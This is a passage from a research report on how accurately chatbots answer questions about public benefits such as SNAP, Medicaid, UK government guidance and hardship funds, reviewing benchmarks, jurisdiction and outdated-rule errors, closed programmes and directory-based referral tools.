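| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

The means are lower than the medians because each model gave some answers that scored very badly. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored at least 0.956, but its mean was 0.810, so the other half averaged no more than 0.665. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who had received several good answers would have little warning before a bad one.

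The models almost never declined to answer. Even the low abstention rates in the table may be too high, since the program that detected abstentions wrongly counted 0.67% of valid answers as abstentions. Only Kimi K2's abstention rate is clearly above that error rate. Majithia and colleagues find the low rates concerning. They are probably right, because a model that answers nearly every question from memory will sometimes answer when it lacks the information to answer correctly.

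### The Guardian's Allowance error

GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, produced one of the clearest examples of a harmful mistake. The question was about Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. According to the Open Data Institute, the research body that led the study, the model's answer wrongly limited the payment to guardians of a child who had died. It also wrongly excluded carers who receive other benefits for the child.

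Both mistakes are false negatives, and the first would exclude almost everyone the payment exists for. The same model made that mistake despite a median score of 0.933. The institute also reports that Qwen3 32B suggested a maternity grant in a part of the UK that does not have it. It gives no count of such errors, and Majithia and colleagues do not report separate scores for benefits questions, so the score on benefits alone could be higher or lower than 0.873.

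### Problems with the UK marking

The expected answers are a weak point because a model wrote them and people checked only a sample. Three reviewers read the same 100 pairs twice. The examples that Majithia and colleagues print include an answer about applying to the tax authority for money to cover an employee's tax refund, in which the money usually arrives within three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" for people who give bank details. The invented asker, apparently an employer, is under 18. A tested model that gave a clearer answer could lose marks for departing from the expected one.

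The instructions for writing questions also made the test easier than real life. They required Qwen to ask only about definite information and avoid words such as "may" and "might", although many benefits questions have conditional answers.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then marked the answers. It split them into claims and decided which claims the expected answer supported. It was also one of the models under test, so it may have favoured its own answers, and its mean of 0.842 was higher than ChatGPT 5.2's. Majithia and colleagues compared 100 outputs from different stages of the process with human judgements and found only minor differences, but they don't give an agreement rate for the marking itself.

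There is a simple way to test whether the marking was too generous. F1@K is highest for a given precision when recall is 1, so:

precision ≥ F1@K ÷ (2 − F1@K)

This also holds for averages, so Claude 4.5 Haiku's mean of 0.873 implies an average precision of at least 0.77. On average, then, the judge found support for at least 77% of the claims in an answer. But those answers contained almost 17 more claims than the expected answers. If an expected answer had 12 facts and Claude's had 29 claims, with each fact supporting one claim, precision could be no higher than 12 ÷ 29, or 0.41, and F1@K no higher than 0.59. For precision to reach 0.77, the judge would have to accept about 22 claims based on those 12 facts.

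With one-to-one matching, a score of 0.77 would require about 57 facts in each expected answer, which is implausible because the expected answers average 499 characters, or roughly 80 words. Either the judge counted several versions of the same fact, or it accepted claims that the expected answer did not contain. The second explanation is more likely, since the splitting step rarely produced overlapping claims. The published means therefore probably overstate how closely the answers matched GOV.UK, though many of the extra claims could be true statements that the short expected answers left out.

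The data only partly support another of the Open Data Institute's conclusions, that accuracy fell when researchers forced models to be more concise. In that part of the study, they showed each model three sample questions and answers. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower, by 0.006 to 0.045. The samples could also have changed the answers in other ways, so this is weak evidence that shorter answers about benefits are less accurate.

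The results are also limited because several of the models tested have newer versions, and many people now use chatbots that search the web. The scores are best read as an estimate of what those models knew about UK government guidance without searching the web.

### Medicaid and the earlier tests

Medicaid has had less testing than SNAP. The most detailed results come from a Georgetown University experiment on both programmes, published by the Digital Government Hub. The experiment found that answers were relevant but incomplete. The first experiments ran between June and September 2024, and the report came out on 24 March 2025 (Beeck Center, *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*, 2025).

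Researchers tested the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o without web access, with benefits questions about seven states. Some questions were general, such as who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas. Others described a person, such as someone in Alaska with a gross monthly income of $1,975 and a net income of $1,760, and asked whether they could get SNAP.

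Medicaid answers averaged 4.2 out of 5 for being current and state-specific and 3.0 for completeness, compared with 4.1 and 2.8 for SNAP. Answers to questions that gave an income scored lowest for being current and state-specific, at 3.8, because the models had trouble finding the current income limit and comparing the income with it. This weakness is serious because that comparison often decides whether someone qualifies for a means-tested programme.

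The Digital Government Hub report concludes that people are probably getting inaccurate information from chatbots, but its scores are only indirect evidence for that. The two reviewers did not rate factual accuracy separately in this experiment and were not experts in the states' policies. The report also converts a score of 2 out of 5 to 40%, although the scale starts at 1, so a 2 is only a quarter of the way up. The finding that answers left out conditions is better supported, because it held for all three models and both programmes. All three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

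An even earlier test covered Medicare, the US health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. *CHATGPT, WHAT IS A DEDUCTIBLE?* (Langston, Charness and Boot, 2023) compared ChatGPT-4, Google's Bard and two voice assistants with a large sample of people on Medicare. Google Assistant, one of the voice assistants, scored significantly lower than the people did. Medicare's eligibility rules differ from those of means-tested programmes, so the study has limited bearing on advice for people short of money.

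### Benefits that nobody seems to have tested

The shortage of Medicaid results matters particularly because states are already introducing Medicaid chatbots. Advocates told Axios they see little evidence of safeguards. Results from 2024 models on a few states' rules cannot show whether these chatbots work.

*PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) describes a test in which five models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 invented US households, with and without a calculation tool. The 14 programmes and taxes include SNAP, Medicaid and Supplemental Security Income, a payment for disabled and older people with low incomes. Such a test could show whether a model calculates the right amount when given a household's details, but not whether it would ask for them.

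We found no comparable tests of advice on disability benefits or housing help, or of answers to questions in languages other than English, though some may exist. The four "disability" questions in Public Benefits Bench's published set are about SNAP rather than disability payments. CitizenQuery-UK covers housing but has no separate score for it.

There is a large gap in the evidence on accuracy in languages other than English, which matters because people who don't read English well may have the most to gain from a chatbot. A Rutgers study of 56 SNAP websites found that 11 had a chatbot and that four of those worked in Spanish, but it didn't measure their accuracy. CitizenQuery-UK is entirely in English, though the Open Data Institute plans to add other languages, including Welsh.

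## Answers that are right for another place or an earlier year

A chatbot can quote a real eligibility rule and still give the wrong answer. It makes a jurisdiction error when the rule applies somewhere else, for example if it gives California's rule on savings to someone in Texas. An outdated answer is for the right place but includes a condition or threshold that has since changed.

Answers that are right for another place or an earlier year are hard to spot because the details are real. Someone who searches for SNAP's $3,000 savings limit will find it on a government website, which seems to confirm an answer that is wrong in most states, whereas a search for an invented programme will probably find nothing. Official guidance usually shows which place and period it covers, but a chatbot may leave these out when it combines several pages into one paragraph.

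In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 70.8% of survey respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information about public services. They trusted the models more than newspapers or television, but less than online search or experts. The survey measured trust in general, so it doesn't show how many people would act on a particular answer without checking it.

### Does $10,000 in savings rule out SNAP?

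Someone who has just lost a job might ask, "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" The federal rules include an asset limit, which caps how much a household can hold in cash, bank accounts and other property that counts. *SNAP* (2026), a memo from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme, gives the limit from 1 October 2026 as $3,000 for most households and $4,750 for those with a member who is disabled or aged 60 or over. Under those rules alone, $10,000 is over both limits.

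Most states relax SNAP's federal income and savings limits through an option called broad-based categorical eligibility (BBCE). A state uses money from Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a federal fund for helping poor families, to provide a small non-cash benefit. It sets its own income and savings limits for that benefit, and households that qualify count as financially eligible for SNAP, so the state's limits replace the federal ones. These households must still meet SNAP's other conditions and have an income low enough to receive a payment. According to USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility*, a household that fails the state's test can still apply under the federal rules, so the option can only widen eligibility.

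A single 45-year-old with $10,000 in savings and no income cannot get SNAP food benefits in Texas, which still has an asset limit. Alabama has no asset limit, according to a state table in *Broad Based Categorical Eligibility*, from the Food Research & Action Center, a US anti-hunger group. The same person there could receive $306 a month, the maximum for one person, if they meet the other conditions. A chatbot that gave an Alabama resident the Texas answer could cost them that money.

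A state can also use BBCE to raise the asset limit without removing it. Nebraska's limit is $25,000, according to Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, so $10,000 is under the limit there. In 2025, Propel counted 13 states with an asset limit, including Nebraska and Texas. The other 37 states and Washington, DC, had none for most applicants. A plain "no" was therefore right in at most 12 states. Propel's list may already be out of date, because USDA's count of places using BBCE has since risen from 44 to 46.

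### Propel's test of 44 models

In August and September 2025, Propel asked the $10,000 question of 44 models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released over about 18 months. It used the same wording each time, did not name a state, and set the models to give their most likely answer rather than a varied one.

The oldest models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, tended to answer that SNAP has asset limits and the person might well be ineligible. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned that some states had dropped the limit, but were vague and sometimes gave old federal figures. The best models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, said the answer depends on the state and listed the 13 states. Some added that $10,000 is under Nebraska's limit.

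This is good evidence that models improved on this question, but it is hard to tell how far. Propel compared the answers in words and published no scores, so there is no count of how many of the 44 were right. It also used Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models it rated best, to run the tests, analyse the answers and check the facts. Propel builds AI tools that guide people through benefits, so it knows the subject well but has a commercial interest in showing that the technology is improving.

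The improved answers still had gaps. In the excerpt Propel printed, GPT-5 wrote that in states without a limit "only your income matters". That leaves out SNAP's work and immigration rules, and the work rules are particularly relevant to someone who has just lost a job.

A model released since then could also have learned the answer from Propel's article without getting better at other questions about savings. Results from Vals AI's SNAP test are somewhat reassuring. Models passed 66.1% of the checklist items on questions about assets, compared with 58.4% overall, although there were only nine such questions.

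The correct answer may soon change. USDA has proposed restricting BBCE and is taking public comments until 10 December 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026). USDA estimates that 6.3 million people would lose SNAP in 2029, the first year of full effect. Only households receiving cash or other TANF help with their continuing basic needs would still qualify automatically (Blessing, 2026, *USDA proposes ending SNAP's broad-based categorical eligibility*). The person in Alabama would then probably be over the limit. But the proposal has no effective date and changes nothing until USDA makes it final. A chatbot that searches the web could find the headlines and wrongly present the proposal as current law.

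### When the chatbot knows the place

Telling a chatbot where you live doesn't always stop it from giving you the rules for somewhere else. In the UK government guidance test, Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, according to the Open Data Institute. Scotland has its own payment, the Best Start Grant, which also covers second and later children, whereas the Sure Start grant is normally only for a first child.

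The answer was a false positive for the Sure Start grant, but it could act as a false negative for the Scottish one, because the woman might apply to the wrong agency, be refused and conclude that no help exists. A test that takes its expected answers from UK government pages can catch the mistake, but it is a weak check on whether a model can identify what Scotland offers instead.

Professional legal research tools also confuse states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. One question was whether a state's law allows it to recover overpaid SNAP benefits from someone's unemployment payments. Alabama's law allows this, but Alaska's does not. Westlaw's tool answered yes for both states and cited unrelated sections of Alaska's law for its Alaska answer. LexisNexis's tool left both states off its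 list of those that allow recovery, so it was wrong about Alabama.

Overall, the Westlaw tool was right 58% of the time and the LexisNexis tool 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the study's researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. These tools search statutes for lawyers, so the percentages do not apply to a claimant's conversation with ChatGPT. But the results show that a system can search a state's own laws and still rely on a provision that doesn't answer the question.

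### Last year's figures

USDA adjusts many SNAP figures every October. The table compares the figures on USDA's eligibility page for the year to September 2026 with those in the memo for the following year. Both sets apply to the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC.

| Federal figure | To 30 September 2026 | From 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset limit, most households | $3,000 | $3,000 |
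| Asset limit, with a disabled member or one aged 60 or over | $4,500 | $4,750 |
| Monthly gross income limit, one person | $1,696 | $1,729 |
| Monthly net income limit, one person | $1,305 | $1,330 |
| Maximum monthly benefit, one person | $298 | $306 |
| Maximum monthly benefit, four people | $994 | $1,023 |

In a state that applies the federal asset limit, a chatbot using the old figure would tell a 62-year-old with $4,600 in savings that they are $100 over the limit, when they are now $150 under it. A single worker earning $1,710 a month before deductions was over the federal gross income limit in September 2026 and under it in October. When thresholds rise with prices, outdated answers are usually too strict, which produces false negatives.

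Accuracy tests go out of date too. Majithia and colleagues expect the answers in their UK test to become outdated almost immediately, because the government changes its website constantly. If testers don't update the expected answers, a model that gives the current rule can score lower than one that gives the old rule. The researchers are developing a system to update the test periodically.

### What the 2025 law changed

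Congress can also change who qualifies. If the new rules are stricter, outdated answers tend to produce false positives. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R.1), which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, tightened SNAP's rules on work and immigration status.

Under the work rule, adults whom SNAP classes as able to work and without dependants can receive benefits for only three months in any 36 unless they work, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month or qualify for an exemption. According to El Cronista's *Don't lose your SNAP benefits in 2027*, the limit now generally covers people aged 18 to 64 who have no child under 14 in their SNAP household. The law also extended the limit to some previously exempt groups, including veterans, homeless people and some former foster youth. The 45-year-old in Alabama might therefore get only three payments, totalling $918, before having to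 meet the work rule.

The law also ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrants who are in the country legally. *Federal Food Assistance Eligibility Changes Impacting Refugees and Immigrants*, from the refugee aid organisation CWS, lists those who can still qualify: citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), Cuban and Haitian entrants, and certain Pacific Islanders. Refugees and people granted asylum must now become permanent residents before they can qualify. Many permanent residents have to wait five years, but those who came as refugees do not.

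A chatbot could get these rules wrong while citing the federal government. USDA's main eligibility page for the year to September 2026 had a notice that the department was updating it for the new law, but it still listed veterans and homeless people among the groups that might be exempt from the work rules. It also still listed five years' residence as one of the ways a lawfully present non-citizen could generally qualify. Someone granted asylum six years ago who had not become a permanent resident could read that and think they were eligible.

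The answer can also depend on when a state applied the change. According to New Jersey's *Federal Changes to SNAP*, the state applied the new immigration rules to applications it received from 10 April 2026. For households approved before that date, the rules took effect only at their next renewal. Two refugees in the same town could therefore have received different but correct answers in May. The state's waiver of the work time limit ended in most places on 31 January 2026 but continued in Camden City and Cape May County.

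Some states also use their own money to help people who lose federal SNAP. In *SNAP Rule #241*, the State of Maine expected its state-funded version to cost more under the new rules but estimated that another 648 people would lose SNAP entirely. A chatbot answer based only on the federal change could wrongly rule out any help for some immigrants in Maine.

### Why models did worse on the immigration rules

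In Vals AI's test, models passed 51.7% of the checklist items on citizenship and immigration questions and 59.6% on work requirements. Vals AI suspects that the latest models were trained on more online discussion of the work rules. This is plausible, but the published data do not establish it.

The gap may be due to chance, because only six of the questions were about immigration, compared with 33 about work. If we assume that average scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The work score is also near the middle, ranking 14th out of 23 topics in Vals AI's current table, although Vals AI writes that questions about work-rule exceptions ranked in the upper half. The work questions may also include some about rules that the 2025 law did not change.

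If the gap is real, USDA's main page cannot explain it alone, because the page was out of date on both work and immigration. Another possible explanation is the later federal guidance on immigrants, which CWS says was confusing. Its charts left refugees and people granted asylum off the list of those exempt from the five-year wait, although the law exempts them once they become permanent residents. CWS reports that some states then wrongly denied SNAP to people in this position. A model that repeated the charts would have made the same mistake.

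The questions may also be harder, because the answer can depend on a person's current status, the status they arrived with and how long they have been a permanent resident. Simple summaries can therefore cause errors. A refugee without a green card who relied on an old summary would wrongly conclude that they qualify, while someone who arrived as a refugee and now has a green card could be put off by reading that "refugees no longer qualify".

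The models could search the web during these tests, so a lack of training text would matter only if their searches didn't make up for it. Vals AI could check its explanation by publishing each topic's scores with and without search. If gaps in training caused the weak immigration answers, search should help more on those questions than on work questions. Comparing models trained before and after July 2025 would also help check the explanation.

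### Missouri's unpublished rule

Sometimes a model cannot find the current local rule, as in Vals AI's published conversation about leftover SNAP money in Missouri. Each state must remove unused money after 274 days but chooses when the count starts. It can start from the last purchase or refund on the account, so that any purchase resets it, or from the day the state paid in each deposit.

The model searched Missouri's public pages but could not find which option the state uses. It reported that the state's internal policy memos were behind a password, so it explained both options and told the person to plan for the stricter one. Under that option, money deposited on 10 May 2026 would expire around 8 February 2027, so the model advised spending it by late January.

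The experts noted that Missouri counts from the deposit date, a rule the reply left out. Vals AI does not show which two of the five checklist items the reply failed, but this rule was probably one of them.

Testers could reasonably take marks off when a model says it could not confirm Missouri's rule. The person asked about Missouri, and a caseworker there could presumably have answered. Missouri may have published the rule even though the model didn't find it, and accepting every "I could not confirm this" would reward models that search badly.

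But counting the reply as wrong on this point would treat an admitted gap like a false statement. If a checklist item requires the state's choice, the scoring would favour guessing, because a model that picks an option at random will pass half the time and one that admits it doesn't know will always fail. Someone wrongly told that purchases reset the count might save up money and lose it. The cautious advice works under either option, and at worst the person buys food earlier than necessary.

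The reply is best described as incomplete but safe. Testers could record whether a reply gives the local rule correctly, gives it wrongly or leaves it open, and separately check whether the advice would protect the person. They should give credit for leaving the rule open only if they have confirmed that the public cannot find it. The reply had other faults. It opened with the statement that the person could keep spending the money "until it's gone", before explaining the time limit, and it included a lot of unrelated material.

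An unpublished rule also makes the checklist harder to verify, because outsiders have no public source to compare it with. Even official experts make mistakes in this kind of work. Afane and colleagues first scored STARA against tables of state law compiled by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. They found that the attorneys had missed self-employment assistance programmes or laws in five states, among other omissions. Correcting the tables raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers corrected the tables only where STARA had appeared to be wrong, so the 92% is not comparable with the other tools' scores.

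### What web search can fix

USDA published its October 2026 figures on 21 August, so a chatbot with web search could have found them in October even if its training had ended months earlier. Search can also find a state's own page if the conversation shows which state applies.

In Vals AI's test, web search raised the average pass rate modestly, from 28.2% to 32.7% when models gave a single reply and from 52.7% to 58.4% when they could hold a conversation. In conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 13.3 points from search, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 3.4. These figures cover every kind of SNAP question, so they do not show how many outdated answers or answers for the wrong jurisdiction search prevented.

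Search cannot find a rule that an agency keeps behind a password. It can also make an answer worse if it returns an outdated official page or a news report about a proposal. A chatbot could reduce these risks by checking the place and date on each source and telling the user which state and year its answer covers. The user could then notice a mismatch even without knowing the rule.

### What agencies can publish

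Vals AI recommends that states publish more of their policies and procedures, in plain language. For the Missouri question, one sentence on the state's card page would be enough. Dates are just as important. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* (2026) includes the period it covers in its title, October 2026 to September 2027, so a person or a program can tell when it expires. New Jersey's page separates applications approved before 10 April from those received later. When a rule changes, replacing the old text is safer than adding a notice above it, because a search system may extract the old paragraph without the notice.

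Vals AI also suggests that agencies add a file called llms.txt to their websites, listing which pages language models should treat as authoritative and when they should send people to a helpline. Maryland is one of only two US states and territories that have one. AI companies can choose whether their systems follow these files, and Vals AI gives no evidence that the files make answers more accurate.

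A model that answers from training alone can't use a rule an agency has just published until the developer retrains the model or connects it to a source that the agency keeps up to date.

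## Hardship programmes, and programmes that have closed or never existed

Hardship programmes are less stable than SNAP. SNAP's thresholds change every October, but the programme continues and a chatbot can find its rules on a government website. A council hardship fund may last a year, and a charity that runs out of money may stop taking applications without updating its website. If someone asks for help with an electricity bill, a chatbot has to check that a programme exists and is open before it can work out whether they qualify.

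### Why hardship help is harder than a benefit

Councils in England pay crisis grants from the Crisis and Resilience Fund, which the government launched in April 2026. Each council decides how to run its scheme, according to *What is the Crisis and Resilience Fund?* (2026), a guide by the charity Turn2us. The schemes differ, according to three council web pages, each titled *Crisis and Resilience Fund*. St Helens Council offers urgent help with fuel, food and utility arrears. Cheshire West and Chester Council lists crisis payments and food support in school holidays. Buckinghamshire Council makes one-off payments after a financial shock, but not for ongoing money problems.

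Finding the right council's page still doesn't settle whether an applicant will get help. Buckinghamshire Council's *Crisis and Resilience Fund policy* (2026) allows help with housing costs only if the council is satisfied that the applicant needs it and that an award is reasonable in their circumstances.

US non-profit hospitals must have a written policy on free or discounted treatment, often called charity care, but each hospital sets its own income limits. Energy companies and mortgage lenders may reduce or pause payments after looking at a customer's budget, often without publishing a threshold for who qualifies. Some charities give grants only to people with a particular illness, former job or home town. There seem to be no published accuracy tests of chatbot advice on hospital, utility or mortgage schemes.

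The written information is also limited. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HoosierHelp*, built a test from Indiana's directory for 211, a free US service that refers people to local help. They dropped 1,364 of 8,787 local records because software could not reliably read the opening hours, and another 2,560 because it could not read which documents an applicant needs. Some help may have no record at all, such as a church's unofficial food bank, an example Miller gives in *I asked ChatGPT for help finding food and this is what happened*, a blog post from the 211 network.

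### Invented, closed or misdescribed

A chatbot may invent a programme or its phone number, or recommend a real programme that has closed. It may also give the wrong conditions for an open programme. For example, support from the Crisis and Resilience Fund is available whether or not someone receives benefits, according to the GB News report *DWP launches new cash payment scheme from April* (Sledge, 2026), but a chatbot may say that only people on benefits can apply.

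People usually discover that a phone number is invented the first time they call it. It can take longer to discover that a programme has closed, because old official pages and news reports still describe it. Wrong eligibility conditions can lead people who qualify to believe that they don't, without anyone noticing the error.

### The Affordable Connectivity Program

The Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of eligible US households, or up to $75 on qualifying Tribal lands. It also gave a one-time discount of up to $100 on a computer or tablet, according to *Affordable Connectivity Program* by USAC, the company that administered it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, launched the programme in December 2021 with $14.2 billion, according to its *Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) Fact Sheet* (2024).

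The Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP), a US broadband subsidy, ran out of money. It stopped accepting applications on 8 February 2024 and ended on 1 June, according to the FCC's *ACP Has Ended for Now* (2024). About 23 million households were due final payments, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Affordable Broadband Program Sputters to a Halt* (2024). A model's training text probably includes a lot of advice to apply, written during the two and a half years the programme ran.

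If a chatbot relies on that advice, someone could sign up for a $55 internet plan expecting to pay $25. They would owe $30 a month more than they planned, or $360 a year. On Tribal lands, the difference could reach $900 a year on a more expensive plan. They may also overlook Lifeline, a separate discount programme for people on low incomes, which USAC describes as active.

The two closing dates also matter because in March 2024 the ACP was still paying towards people's bills but was closed to new applicants. The FCC described the programme as ended "for now", so a chatbot should check whether Congress has funded it again rather than assume it is still closed.

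### England's Household Support Fund

The Household Support Fund, which paid for much of the crisis help that English councils gave from 2021, ended on 31 March 2026. The Crisis and Resilience Fund replaced it the next day and runs until 31 March 2029. Sledge puts the new fund's budget at £1 billion a year. Ealing Council warns residents that the fund is "not a like-for-like replacement", because it concentrates on crisis support and prevention.

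The new fund also replaced Discretionary Housing Payments, which helped tenants whose benefits did not cover their rent. According to DWP's *Crisis and Resilience Fund* guidance for councils, the fund's Housing Payments took over in England from April 2026, with a phased transition.

An out-of-date answer may do little harm here. If a chatbot tells a tenant in Luton to ask the council for a Discretionary Housing Payment, staff can direct them to the Housing Payment that Luton Council now offers. The tenant might lose a few days, which could be serious if they are close to eviction. A chatbot that has information about the closure but not the replacement could do more harm, because it would correctly say that the old scheme has ended and the tenant might never contact the council.

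Parents could also lose out by relying on last year's help. Buckinghamshire Council spent £2.32 million of the old fund on holiday food vouchers in the year to March 2026. Its web page lists that spending below the rules for the new crisis payments, so a search system could extract the old paragraph and suggest that vouchers are still available. A parent counting on one for August might then have to find money for food at short notice. Unlike the loss in the ACP example, this one has no standard amount, because each council decides what to pay.

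### How often chatbots invent help

There seems to be no published rate for how often chatbots invent hardship programmes. The closest evidence comes from Shah, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Charting a Path to the Quintuple Aim*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 three questions in the role of a Philadelphia doctor whose patients needed housing, transport or food. Three reviewers looked up the recommended services online and found that every service existed, was operating and had correct contact details.

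The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If the three answers named 20 services in all, finding no errors would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%, even if each service were an independent test. The housing answer also relied on established bodies such as the Philadelphia Housing Authority, which are easier to get right than a small, new fund. The researchers didn't contact the organisations, so they could not tell whether any could take new clients.

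*HalluDetect* (2025) describes a legal chatbot that gave two phone numbers for a consumer disputes commission in Tripura, India, that were not in the documents it had retrieved. The analysis rated this 5 for severity, compared with 1 for an unsupported but harmless offer of further help. The numbers could still have been correct, so a tester would have to check them.

Cases of chatbots giving wrong phone numbers are better documented for mental health crises. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the chatbots its researchers tested gave US emergency numbers at first. Just over half gave the right number after the researchers entered a location. A Scienceline article on what appears to be the same study gives ratings for 29 chatbots. Most of the wrong numbers were probably real numbers for another country, so they do not show how often chatbots invent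 numbers.

Chatbots have also misdescribed real grant-makers. Charity Times' *AI funding searches 'littered with errors', research suggests* reports on an early test in which chatbots listed large UK funders. The researchers suspected that Google's Bard had read the Robertson Trust's plan to give £200 million over ten years as an annual figure, which would overstate its giving tenfold. The test concerned the size of funders rather than grants to individuals, and Google has since replaced Bard.

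Evaluations of debt advice add little. The UK consumer group Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common money questions, including some on debt. It chose the questions from search trends, so they are unlikely to show whether a chatbot knows about a particular council's or charity's fund. The US broadcaster WTVR cites a NerdWallet finding that about one in ten Americans who had asked a chatbot about personal finance said they had received inaccurate information. People can report only the errors they notice, so the true share could be much higher. An interviewee also told WTVR they feared that for-profit debt settlement companies will pay to appear in chatbots' answers, but this is speculation.

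### Restricting answers to a directory

The most direct way to stop a chatbot inventing services is to restrict it to those listed in a maintained directory. The software can then copy the name and phone number from each service's directory record instead of having the model generate them. The model still has to choose the right record, and *HoosierHelp* measures how well it does this.

Li and colleagues tested seven models in 240 conversations with simulated users, using a directory of 3,971 Indiana listings. A model had to ask about the person's needs, search the directory and choose from the results. In half the conversations, no service matched the user's first choice. For example, a user might want a Friday appointment and, only if the model asked, mention that Thursday would also work. The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right service or services, and how often its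 searches included exactly the right conditions.

| Model | Right service, all conversations | First choice available | First choice unavailable | Right search conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 72.5% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.7% | 85.0% | 38.3% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.5% | 69.2% | 45.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.1% | 78.3% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
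| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.1% | 69.2% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4% | 60.8% | 30.0% | 34.6% |

On average, the models chose correctly in 74% of conversations when the first choice was available and 43% when it was not. Some stopped after a search returned no results, while others loosened too many conditions or failed to use what the user had said earlier. The gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

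Qwen3.7-Max sometimes chose the right service partly by luck. It chose correctly in 67.5% of conversations but searched with the right conditions in only 36.7%, so in at least 30.8% it chose the right service despite omitting a condition or getting one wrong. For a real person, the missing condition could be a document they don't have or an eligibility rule they don't meet.

The test was stricter than real life in that each need had only one correct service, whereas another nearby food bank might serve a real person equally well. But the simulated services could not be full or closed. Li and colleagues warn that their listings may not reflect current availability or eligibility rules.

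### When the directory is out of date

*Evaluating user experiences with an AI chatbot for health-related social needs* (Sezgin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) tested DAPHNE, a chatbot that takes its recommendations only from Findhelp, a live US directory. The 128 participants were caregivers with household incomes under $40,000, and 94% said it helped them identify relevant services. DAPHNE correctly identified what users wanted in 1,511 of 1,523 messages (99%). This figure does not measure the accuracy of the referrals, including how many of the services were open or would accept the person. The directory could not answer some questions about eligibility, and DAPHNE told users so.

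Other systems combine a fixed collection with fresh web pages. *Providers of relief in distress* (Nazar, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes LLooMi, which uses a human-checked collection of services and periodically collects the source pages again. It reports 92.4% average answer correctness across subjects from first aid to immigration, so this figure doesn't measure how often referrals work either. Automatic updates can catch a closure quickly, but someone still has to check that the software has extracted the new information correctly.

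Nava Labs' *Helping Goodwill case managers connect clients with tailored resource referrals* describes a tool for staff at Goodwill, a US non-profit that helps people find work. The tool searches the web and a set of documents that the team maintains, and case managers can check the results before giving them to clients. This adds local knowledge, for example that a food bank near East Austin takes people by appointment only. Nava Labs gives no error rates and describes keeping the documents up to date as ongoing work.

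Directories also differ in what they list. *Geographically Indexed Referral Databases to Address Social Needs in the Emergency Department* reports 408 standardised searches of 211 and Aunt Bertha, which is now called Findhelp. On average, 211 listed 41 food services per ZIP code and Aunt Bertha listed 76. The longer list may have been more complete, or may have contained more duplicates and closed services. Either way, a chatbot that uses only one directory should not tell someone that no other help exists.

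Directory operators can find stale entries by tracking what happens to referrals. Northwestern University's *HHS Referral Systems Measurement and Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends separating providers that actively use the system from those that are merely listed, and recording how many referrals providers reject for lack of capacity and how many cases the first referral resolves. These checks matter even if every listing is genuine. In *Enhancing cancer care through digital social care referrals*, 39% of patients on a referral platform connected with a service, and earlier studies reported rates of 10% to 23%. To measure the harm from a chatbot's referrals to closed or non-existent programmes, testers would therefore need to compare them with ordinary referrals.

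Updating a closed programme's record is better than deleting it. If a chatbot searches for the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) and finds nothing, it may rely on what it learned in training and recommend the programme anyway. The updated record would show that the ACP stopped taking applications on 8 February 2024, ended on 1 June 2024 and has no direct replacement, but that Lifeline may help. The record for the Household Support Fund would give its end date and refer people to their council's Crisis and Resilience Fund.

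## Questions that leave out the deciding fact

Even when a programme is open and a chatbot has the current local rule, the chatbot may lack a fact that only the person asking can supply. Suppose someone in a state that applies the federal asset limit writes, "I have $4,000 in savings, can I get SNAP?" The limit is $3,000, or $4,750 if a household member is disabled or aged 60 or over, so the answer depends on who lives in the home, which the person hasn't said.

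A question is underspecified if its meaning is clear but its answer depends on a fact the asker did not give. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this from an ambiguous question, which has more than one possible meaning. "Can I get help with heating?" is ambiguous because it could be about a fuel bill or a broken boiler. Underspecified questions are harder to spot because they look complete. A parent who asks about the savings limit without mentioning their disabled child probably doesn't know that the child raises it.

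### Four ways to respond

A chatbot can assume the missing fact, ask for it, answer conditionally or decline. The table shows how each response might look for the savings question.

| Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | "No, the limit is $3,000." | A false negative if anyone at home is disabled or aged 60 or over |
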